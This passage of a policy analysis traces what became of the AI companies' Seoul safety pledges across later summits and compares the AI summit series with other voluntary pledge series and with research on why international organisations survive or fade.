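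The governments that endorsed the text include the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Getting them onto one list is a diplomatic success for India, but it also suggests that endorsing the text commits them to little. China endorsed it after being "all but absent" from the summit, in Perrigo's words. The United States endorsed it in the same week that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

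### Plans for Geneva

In August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gave the summit the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities. The first is AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all. The second is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, which gives safety a more visible place than it had in New Delhi. But "safe use" could mean anything from protecting children online to preventing the catastrophes discussed at Bletchley, and the government has kept the framework open so that it can respond to new developments.

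Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the CERN laboratory from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate the preparations as the government's delegate. Before the summit, governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can join a series of consultations called "Road to Geneva", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Outsiders might be able to use these consultations to ask for a session on past pledges.

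The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In 2025 it hoped to use existing funds and sponsors to avoid any extra cost to the federal budget. It now promises that financial contributions will not influence the agenda or the political results, which would matter a lot if AI companies were among the sponsors. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti expects the summit to succeed despite its rather small budget.

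### The hosts' choices and world politics

Hosts began broadening the summits before Donald Trump's election in November 2024, so his return to office does not explain the retreat from safety well. Britain and South Korea widened the agenda in the spring of 2024. The French governance group worked for seven months before the Paris summit, so it must have started in about July 2024. The hosts chose the broader themes and the longer guest lists themselves. The handling of the safety report in Paris also depended on rooms and schedules, which a host controls.

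World politics influenced who signed more than the host did. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Joe Biden and refused in Paris three weeks after Trump took office. A French host devoted to safety would still have faced Vance, and probably a firmer refusal. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

The two causes are harder to separate in New Delhi. The American position had not obviously softened, but India offered a text that didn't mention the UN or existential risk, and the Americans endorsed it. India may have written it that way to win their support, or because it cared more about development. China's low attendance is also hard to attribute to one cause. China is India's strategic rival and might have sent few people anyway, but the summit also fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

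Where companies build AI limits what a host can do. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Perrigo that almost all of the most advanced systems are developed in the United States, with a little development in China. Switzerland cannot make either government accept new limits, but it can invite the companies to report on their earlier promises, as Britain and South Korea planned to do in 2024. That would take an hour in the programme and would not require 90 signatures.

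## What became of the safety pledges AI companies made in Seoul?

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. But by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

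### Three outcomes and one deadline

The signatories included most of the leading American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and also IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China.

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight promises under three outcomes:

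- Companies manage the risks of their most advanced models. They assess severe risks before release, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below them. If they cannot, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Companies are accountable for doing this, which means assigning people and money to it and keeping their internal rules under review.
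- Companies are open about it with outsiders, except where publication would increase the risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information.

To show that they had done all this, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the core of a framework an if-then commitment. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree build a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add safeguards before release, or stop if no safeguard is good enough.

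According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the pledges were meant to get companies to identify such red lines themselves, in the hope that an informal industry consensus would follow. Carnegie saw the commitments as a minimum, not a replacement for regulation.

The text sets no deadline after Paris and names no one to receive or check the frameworks. Companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help judge whether they are following their frameworks, so a company could comply by answering that nobody does. Companies may also change their approach if they announce the change and give their reasons. The commitments therefore start a pledge cycle with a promise and a date, but don't provide for a review or a next promise.

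The British government kept the official list of signatories on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It last updated the page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, to add companies. Four joined after Seoul: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

### A rush before Paris

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted.

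Many of the others published theirs shortly before the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an update from Google DeepMind and a progress report from OpenAI. He took these as a sign that the industry was taking its promises seriously. Climate pledges also tend to arrive shortly before a meeting, and the Paris summit had the same effect even though France, its host, had little interest in the subject.

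The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published the most detailed count at the deadline, grading the sixteen original signatories. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that six companies had fully met the commitment, four had partly met it and six had fallen short. Mistral, Meta and xAI were among the ten that missed at least one component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project exists to hold AI companies to account, so it may grade strictly, but no government published its own count for comparison.

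### Who has a framework now?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the published policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table, based on that list, shows where the twenty signatories stood in December 2025.

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
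| Published something related | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | None |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had at least partly met the commitment in February 2025, and ten of the sixteen had a framework in December. The companies that missed the deadline seem not to have met it later, whereas most of the countries that missed their February deadline for climate pledges did submit later. Those governments had a conference ahead of them and a public registry that showed who had not submitted, while Mistral, which missed the AI deadline, had neither after the Paris summit closed.

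Little had changed by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers on evidence up to early June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul pledges.

Mistral told Axios that the institute's grading penalises developers who release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). That is a reasonable objection to the grade, but Mistral promised to publish a document, which an open developer can do as easily as any other. It has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which asks companies to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that the public cannot read.

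None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but Chinese companies have made safety promises at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. An updated version followed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with five new signatories and a new promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". The Seoul commitments have had no second round. Having a standing organisation may have helped the Chinese pledges get one, though companies in China also have strong reasons to sign whatever a state-backed body proposes.

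### What the frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that leaves out much of what it promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. (The Seoul text allows thresholds of other kinds, so some of the remaining companies could argue that they comply.)

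Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give Anthropic the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median is 18 per cent. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company could score 54 per cent just by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

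SaferAI compared similar participants with one another, which the official climate reviews do not do. It could do this without a mandate from any summit because the frameworks are public and there are only twelve of them. It could assess only what companies had written down, not what they do.

Much of the wording also leaves companies free to do as they like. They "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who in the company makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without clear justification, although the Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons for changes.

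By July 2026 companies had also retreated from their most demanding promise. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several members of its grading panel share its views, but anyone can check the finding by comparing versions of the documents.

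METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and the summer of 2026, the last five beginning with version 3.0 in February 2026. The institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change that version 3.0 made to its pause commitments. No common register records such changes, so a reader who wants to know whether a company still promises what it promised in Paris has to compare the versions for each signatory.

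### Two summits without a review

No official session in Paris or New Delhi appears to have examined what the companies had done. In Paris, companies presented their frameworks in hotels outside the official programme, and a company that had missed the deadline could attend the summit without having to explain why.

The next opportunity came a year later in New Delhi, in the same month that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute as saying that participants discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that these did not reach the official outcome.

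India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced new company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists eleven participants in *The Big Picture* (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

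The companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, which should help governments understand the effect on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings, so that the systems work better outside the English-speaking world.

Seven of these companies had also signed in Seoul, but the New Delhi commitments contain nothing about severe risks, thresholds or halting development. They do not cancel the Seoul promises, which remain in force on paper although their deadline has passed. The new commitments took the place in the summit programme where a second round of safety promises might have gone. Stuart Russell, who had been scathing about the Paris text, was glad that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

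The New Delhi commitments improve in one respect on the Seoul text, which set a deadline but no channel for reporting. The usage statistics are due "by the next AI Summit", which Switzerland has since scheduled for June 2027, and companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary questionnaire with public answers. But Meta, which signed in New Delhi, had not submitted a Hiroshima report by June 2026, according to the institute's index.

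### The White House pledges

In 2023, before the Seoul summit, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, which also had no system for checking whether they were kept. The commitments covered matters such as testing, watermarks and security, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest attempt to find out whether they did.

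The researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to research on social risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched for evidence on each of 16 companies, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence and 0 otherwise.

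The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers.

Companies scored worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the company had not published evidence. Its security could be poor, but a company with excellent security also has good reason not to describe it in public. Some of the companies hardly develop models of their own, so the promise may never have suited them.

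An official reviewer could resolve these cases by asking to see the evidence in confidence. The White House did not appoint one, which the study identifies as a central flaw in the design. The Seoul text provided for companies to share sensitive details with their home governments, but it did not make any government responsible for requesting them. Outside researchers can therefore score what companies publish, often very thoroughly, but they cannot assess the most important evidence when it is secret.

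On average, the companies in the study had published evidence for about half of what they promised. This also counts against the idea that companies ignore a promise as soon as nobody is checking, though some would surely have tested their models and paid for reports of security flaws without the pledges. The researchers recommend that future commitments be more precise, suit the companies that make them, and require them to report what they did, perhaps after six months.

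### A report with its own staff

The International AI Safety Report is a useful comparison because it came from the same summits. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented an interim version at the time of the Seoul summit, and the first full edition was ready for the Paris summit. By then, according to Wildeford, about 100 experts had contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries, the UN and the EU supported it.

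The report continued after the hosts lost interest. Its writers published shorter updates after the Paris summit, including one on safeguards in November 2025, and released the second full edition in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

It could do this because it has its own secretariat, in Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The staff stay in place when the summit moves to another country, and they can start work without waiting for the next host to put the report on an agenda. This gives the report much of what a permanent institution would provide, though it depends heavily on one government's willingness to fund it.

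The *International AI Safety Report* has also begun to track the Seoul pledges. According to its November update (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025), at least 12 companies have published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025, and many frameworks do not connect a model's capabilities to the harm they could do in the real world. The 2026 edition sets out several companies' risk categories and thresholds side by side. The report is the nearest thing to an official record of the frameworks, but it does not grade companies or require them to respond.

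Bengio's team needs money and willing scientists to produce another edition of its report, whereas new safety pledges require companies to accept constraints that may lose them customers. The report's survival suggests that a small staff can keep work going through several changes of host. It is much less certain that the same staff could have persuaded Mistral to publish a framework or Meta to keep its pause pledge.

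### Hosts, Washington, competition and new laws

By the summer of 2026, some of the companies that made pledges in Seoul had not published a framework, no summit had reviewed the frameworks that existed, and leading companies had weakened theirs. These failures may well have different causes.

The change of hosts best explains the missing review. Britain and South Korea had planned for companies to report in Seoul on their Bletchley promises. The French and Indian programmes had no slot for such reports. A review in Paris would also have drawn attention to Mistral, the French developer that the summit was promoting, though there is no evidence that this affected the programme. The choice of host does not explain which companies published, because companies from several countries met the Paris deadline even though France hardly asked about it.

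The change of government in Washington is a weak explanation for the missing frameworks. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the deadline, and if companies had stopped caring because he did, the American ones should have lagged behind. But nine of the eleven American signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, compared with three of the nine from other countries. This comparison is rough, because American companies are also among the largest developers and some had frameworks before Seoul.

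The American government may have been a bigger reason that no second round of safety pledges followed. The most important signatories are American, and after Vance's speech in Paris, a host that wanted new safety promises would have been asking them to go against what their own government evidently wanted. In New Delhi, the same companies made commitments on usage statistics and language tests, which nobody in Washington had reason to oppose. Because the host and the American government both changed between Seoul and Paris, it is impossible to tell from the summits what either change would have done alone.

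Competition is the most likely cause of the weaker frameworks. Wildeford warned in Paris that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the rest. Some companies weakened their pause pledges by making them depend on what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues had already found several frameworks that measured risk relative to other developers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

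The companies cite competition, which is also a convenient excuse for them. They were already competing hard in May 2024, when they promised to stop without any such condition. Competition may have intensified since then, or the promise may have been easy to make in 2024 because no model was close to a threshold. The frameworks alone don't show which explanation is right.

If competition is to blame, the lack of a review matters more, because a company that will pause only if others do needs to know what the others are doing. At present it has to rely on what competitors choose to publish, a few non-profits, and rumour.

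New laws led companies to keep revising their frameworks without prompting from a summit. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

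For the largest American developers, the promise to publish has become a legal duty, overseen by regulators instead of the summit. This is arguably the best outcome for a voluntary pledge. The change came too late to explain why the Paris summit held no review in February 2025, but by the time of the New Delhi summit, a host could have thought the matter was already being dealt with. The laws have not brought in the Chinese signatories, and they leave companies to write much of the content themselves.

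Laws such as California's may even have weakened some of the pledges. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it, and Anthropic changed its pause commitments less than two months after the Californian law took effect. Competition would also have pushed the company in that direction. Dated records of each change, with the reasons the Seoul text asks for, would help to distinguish the law's effect from that of competition, as would questions from someone the companies felt obliged to answer.

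The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a partial test, because the host will have changed again while Trump is still in office and the companies are still competing. If Switzerland asks for a report on the frameworks and the companies provide one, it will seem much more likely that the hosts were responsible for the silence in Paris and New Delhi.

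## Have other pledge series lasted without a permanent office?

The AI summits are three years old, but governments have run other series of meetings without a permanent office for much longer. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) collected data on such series, which they call informal intergovernmental organisations. Senior officials meet regularly, but the groups have no binding treaty or permanent secretariat, so governments can work together without handing power to an international body. Not all of these groups collect pledges, and those that do have had very different outcomes.

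### "House gifts" for nuclear security

In 2010 Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit, to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Leaders agreed on a joint communiqué each time, but its recommendations were voluntary and full of caveats. The firmer promises were "house gifts", which countries chose for themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* gives examples such as repatriating weapons-usable material, training security staff and updating national laws. All 53 participating states made such pledges at one or more of the summits, and states reported their progress at the following summit.

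The Nuclear Security Summits' pledge cycle worked without a secretariat, and outside groups tracked whether states kept their pledges. Shortly before the Seoul summit, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) assessed the 2010 pledges for two American non-profits in *The Nuclear Security Summit*. Countries had completed about 80 per cent of them, according to Davenport (2012) in *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit*. The Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* reports that states took more than 935 actions to strengthen nuclear security over the whole series, or about 18 per state.

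House gifts were easy to check, since it was clear whether a country had shipped out its spare uranium. They also had a firm deadline, because the next host was known by the end of each summit. But countries chose their own gifts, so a government could promise something it had already started. Counting actions can also give a training course the same weight as removing enough uranium for a bomb. After the 2014 summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, complained that many countries with large amounts of nuclear material had stayed out of the main "gift baskets", the joint pledges that groups of countries had been making since 2012.

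The series ended in 2016, as planned. Two years earlier, the same non-profit had asked which institution would keep attention on nuclear security afterwards. At the last summit, leaders left the work to five existing bodies, most of them with permanent staff, and adopted an action plan for each. The five included the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol. The atomic agency has since held conferences on nuclear security, but leaders no longer gather every two years to report on their house gifts.

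Obama hosted both the first summit and the last, so the series never had to continue after its founding government lost interest. The AI summits have faced that problem since Paris.

### The Summit for Democracy

The Summit for Democracy, which Joe Biden launched in December 2021, did face that test. About 100 governments made over 750 commitments at the first meeting, according to the White House's *Delivering on the Biden-Harris Administration's Commitment to Democratic Renewal* (2024). The commitments covered subjects such as media freedom, financial transparency and the rule of law. Governments were supposed to start carrying them out during a "Year of Action".

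Reviewers had little evidence of whether governments kept their pledges, and there seems to be no overall figure for how many of the 750 commitments governments fulfilled. *Democratic Engagement after Two Summits for Democracy* (2023), a review by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, drew on governments' speeches and self-reports, along with interviews and surveys. A self-report shows that a government wants credit for progress, which is some evidence that it took the pledge seriously but weak evidence that it kept the pledge.

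The later summits also put less weight on government pledges, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *GDC Pledges Report 2024* (2024). The coalition's members, mostly civil society groups, had meant their own pledges to complement those of governments. They kept making pledges in 2023 and 2024 and reviewed their progress on the earlier ones. Brookings' *Advancing Summit for Democracy commitments* (2024), published in the week of the third summit, still called for more monitoring and more reporting of results.

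That third summit, in Seoul in March 2024, seems to have been the last. No country came forward to host a fourth, and Biden left office ten months after the Seoul summit. South Korea had shown that another country could host, but it did so while the founding government was still in power and supported the series. The pledges have not formally lapsed, but governments have no further meeting at which to report on them.

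### A partnership with its own reviewers

Some of the democracy pledges did get a review, because governments had also put them into their plans for the Open Government Partnership (OGP). Eight governments, including the United States and Brazil, founded the partnership in 2011 to make government more transparent. Each member writes an action plan with domestic civil society groups, and the plan usually covers two to four years. Independent reviewers assess the plan and its results, and the member then writes another. The chairs rotate every year, but a permanent support unit keeps the schedule.

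Open Government Partnership's *OGP Commitments that Include a Summit Pledge* tracks the pledges that governments brought over from the democracy summits. Reviewers label a commitment "ambitious" if it could bring binding changes across government, and separately label it "early results" if carrying it out has already led to significant improvements. They mark commitments they haven't yet assessed as pending. Readers can therefore check whether an ambitious commitment, or a modest one, led to improvements, which they can't do from the summits' own records.

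The partnership and the summits both began with strong support from an American president, and they shared many members and subjects. The partnership has continued through three changes of president, while the summits did not continue after the first.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The partnership had eight founders, so it never depended as heavily on one government. A government that moved a summit pledge into its action plan was probably more serious about it than one that didn't, so better results for those pledges would not prove that the reviewers caused them. Members can also get poor reviews for years without doing much about them.

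### The G20

A permanent office isn't essential for survival. The G20 has no secretariat, yet leaders of the largest economies have met under its name since the 2008 financial crisis. It completed its first full cycle of presidencies in 2025, according to the *G20@20 Review Report* (2025) from South Africa's G20 presidency. The United States took over for 2026.

The G20's pledges differ from climate pledges because members usually make them together, in the summit declaration. The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has checked compliance with a selection of them since 2008. It gives a member +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partial progress and −1 for failing. The group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* gives an average of +0.40 over 13 priority commitments. The group converts scores to percentages by adding 1 and halving the result, so +0.40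 becomes 70 per cent.

The 70 per cent score gives credit for partial progress, so it isn't the share of promises that members kept. A group that made partial progress on every promise and finished none would score 50 per cent. Still, the score covers only about six months of work after the Rio summit, and it had risen from 64 per cent in an interim count, so members kept working on their commitments after the summit ended.

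The G20 has no secretariat of its own. It manages without one partly because its membership is small and stable, so governments can work out the order of hosts years ahead. A troika of hosts helps to carry work over. The G20 also relies on other organisations' staff. Leaders regularly ask the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and similar bodies for reports, and the OECD supported the review of the G20's first cycle.

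Even so, the agenda suffers when hosts change. Business Report (2025), a South African news outlet, says the review found that the G20 did well in global crises but has become less effective in recent years, partly because of geopolitical tensions, an overcrowded agenda and weak continuity between presidencies. The handover to the United States put particular strain on the troika, which can't carry much over when one member shuts out another. The American government boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and Donald Trump then said that South Africa would not be invited to the next one.

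The AI summits could hardly copy the G20's longevity. Leaders attend G20 summits mainly to meet one another, which keeps the meetings going but does little for the pledges. They would probably still attend if nobody made another pledge.

### What COP presidencies leave behind

COP presidencies are a closer parallel to the AI summits because each new host likes to launch its own voluntary initiatives. Governments, companies and cities can join without any treaty obligation. For example, participants in the Global Methane Pledge, launched at the Glasgow conference in 2021, aim to collectively cut methane emissions by at least 30 per cent from 2020 levels by 2030.

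How many of these initiatives are still active depends heavily on the test used. Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Climate Action 2022*, counted 601 climate initiatives launched since 2013 at COPs and other summits, and classed 85 per cent as active. But a young initiative could qualify just by having a target date in 2022 or later. The researchers also found that about 60 per cent produced none of the output their purpose required, such as training events for an initiative set up to train people or campaign material for one set up to campaign.

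Even that test is lenient, since a training event may change nothing. Chan, Hale and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits*, found no improvement among the initiatives from later summits, even though organisers had more practice by then.

A newer study looks only at initiatives in which national governments took part. Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma (2025), in *Ten Years of Paris Agreement*, examined 203 of them, launched between the Paris conference of 2015 and the Baku conference of 2024:

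- 5 per cent had achieved their goals
- 39 per cent published regular updates on their progress
- 32 per cent showed some activity but published updates only now and then
- 6 per cent had published nothing since the announcement
- 17 per cent had stalled or showed no verifiable activity

Five per cent is about ten initiatives. Many of the others have goals for 2030 or later, so it's too early to call them failures. But only 47 per cent had a clearly defined target, and 28 per cent had a budget.

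The study found that initiatives with staff, monitoring and funding had made more progress. More than 70 per cent of those that published regular updates had organisational and monitoring arrangements, while only 14 per cent of the stalled ones had any monitoring. This is weaker evidence for a permanent office than it seems, because the result is partly circular. The researchers judged progress by whether an initiative published regular updates, and publishing updates is much of what a monitoring arrangement does. The same problem affects their finding that 80 per cent of the successful initiatives had clear targets, because it is hard to show that an initiative without a target has achieved its goal.

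Britain, which hosted the Glasgow conference, led 33 of these initiatives, more than any other country and ahead of the United Arab Emirates, which hosted in 2023 and led 18. A presidency attracts about one and a half times as many partners as an ordinary government on average, but its influence fades when its year ends. Kuramochi and colleagues found that the membership of 12 major Glasgow initiatives had changed only marginally a year later. The initiatives could have closed about a third of the gap between the 2030 climate pledges and a path to 1.5°C if the original signatories had delivered in full, and nearly three-quarters if every country had joined.

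By contrast, Brazil used earlier initiatives to organise its own programme when it hosted COP30 in 2025. The presidency announced that its teams had found over 600 initiatives from the previous ten years, of which 300 were still active. According to UNFCCC's *COP30 Action Agenda Outcomes Report* (2025), 189 initiatives reported their results to the UN's online portal that year, six times as many as in 2024, when about 30 would have reported.

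The portal already existed, but many initiatives reported only once a host put effort into asking them. Brazil would have found it much harder to get these reports without a register that had outlasted the previous hosts. Still, most of the 482 initiatives in its programme did not report, and the next presidency had no obligation to ask again.

The table compares the five cases using only the latest or most complete figures. The shares in the fifth column measure different things.

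| Series | Who pledged | Number of pledges | Who tracked them | Share kept | What happened after the founding host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits | 53 states | More than 935 actions over four summits | States themselves and American non-profits | About 80% of the 2010 pledges by 2012 | Two other hosts, then a planned end in Washington |
| Summit for Democracy | About 100 governments | Over 750 at the first summit | Mostly governments themselves | Unknown | No further summit after Biden left office |
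| Open Government Partnership | National and local governments | A new action plan every two to four years | Independent reviewers | Reviewers grade each pledge | Continues under rotating chairs |
| G20 | Large economies | 13 priority commitments checked for 2024 | University researchers | Average score of 70% | Continues under rotating hosts |
| COP presidencies' initiatives | Governments, companies, cities and others | 203 initiatives involving governments | Outside researchers and a UN portal | 5% had achieved their goals | About a fifth stalled or silent since launch |

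### Why some organisations die

Because a few cases can fit almost any theory, some political scientists have looked for patterns across many organisations. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2014. They drew most of them at random from a list of 534, keeping the list's mix of subjects and regions, and added a few prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, successors had replaced 16, and existing organisations had absorbed nine.

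The researchers used a Cox model, a method common in medical studies of patient survival. It estimates the risk that an organisation will cease to exist once it has reached a given age, and how much each factor raises or lowers that risk. The researchers tested the size of the secretariat, the flexibility of the founding treaty, and outside pressures such as wars between members and shrinking economies.

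Secretariat size had by far the clearest link to survival. Organisations with more than 50 staff had between about a tenth and a quarter of smaller ones' risk of dying. The coefficient ranged from −1.46 to −2.32, depending on which other features were in the model, which gives risk ratios of 0.23 to 0.10 (*e* raised to the coefficient). If half of a group of small organisations died within 50 years, about 7 to 15 per cent of otherwise similar large ones would.

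Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Three of them, including the League of Nations, collapsed after upheavals on the scale of the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. Clauses that make a treaty easier to amend or leave had no measurable effect on survival, although negotiators often put a lot of effort into them.

The true effect of staff may be smaller than this, for two reasons. First, the researchers had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the rest had failed. When they found no sign of a sizeable staff, they usually classed the organisation as small, so one that failed unnoticed could count as small just because nobody had written about its staff. Second, the figures come mostly from an organisation's last year in the data, when a failing one may already have shrunk. However, the researchers checked older records and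 found that few organisations had moved between the two size groups.

The result also doesn't transfer easily to the AI summits. Debre and Dijkstra counted a body as an organisation only if it had a secretariat, so they compared large offices with small ones, rather than with no office at all. A new office for the AI summits would surely start with fewer than 50 people. Some small offices do last, such as the 13-person one at the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms exports. The AI series is also still in its first 20 to 30 years, when organisations are most likely to cease to exist.

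### Zombies

An organisation can survive and still achieve little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied 70 economic organisations, all with secretariats, whose members had agreed to promote free trade among themselves. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were effectively dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which still held meetings but made little progress towards their goals.

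Gray separated living organisations from zombies using a standard economic model that predicts how much two countries will trade, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, whether they share a language and similar facts. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it held meetings and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if it met but its members traded less. The test is rough, since trade can fall short for reasons that no secretariat can influence, but it does account for the fact that poor and distant countries can be expected to trade less.

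Gray looked at the quality and independence of the staff instead of their number. Quality is hard to observe, so Gray used the extra pay that the US State Department offers diplomats for living in the secretariat's city, on the assumption that talented people avoid unpleasant postings. The extra pay was zero for Brussels, 25 per cent for Jakarta and 50 per cent for Freetown. Gray scored independence from 0 to 5, based on what the staff could do in practice. A secretariat that gathers information and gives advice scores 2, and one that can veto proposals scores 4.

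Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats were in attractive cities and had more autonomy. Both links held after Gray accounted for members' wealth, conflicts between them and how similarly they voted at the UN, though some of the results are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The climate secretariat would score well on location, since Bonn is a pleasant city, but probably only about 2 for autonomy, because it is not allowed to judge pledges.

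Rotating leadership is a risk even for a group with a permanent office. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade organisation in North Africa, had a secretariat and a presidency that rotated among its members. In 1994 Libya refused to take its turn. Algeria tried to revive the group with a summit in 2001, but it collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. The members did not meet in full again until 2012.

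Organisations can also stay active by changing what they do. The Economic Community of West African States made little headway on trade after its founding in 1975, then turned to security in 1990 and built a respected peacekeeping force. In a later policy brief, Gray treats change as a separate category from stagnation and decline. The AI summits may fit that category. They are thriving by attendance, but someone who counted only meetings and guests would not notice that the safety pledges had dropped out.

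### Is the office a cause or a sign?

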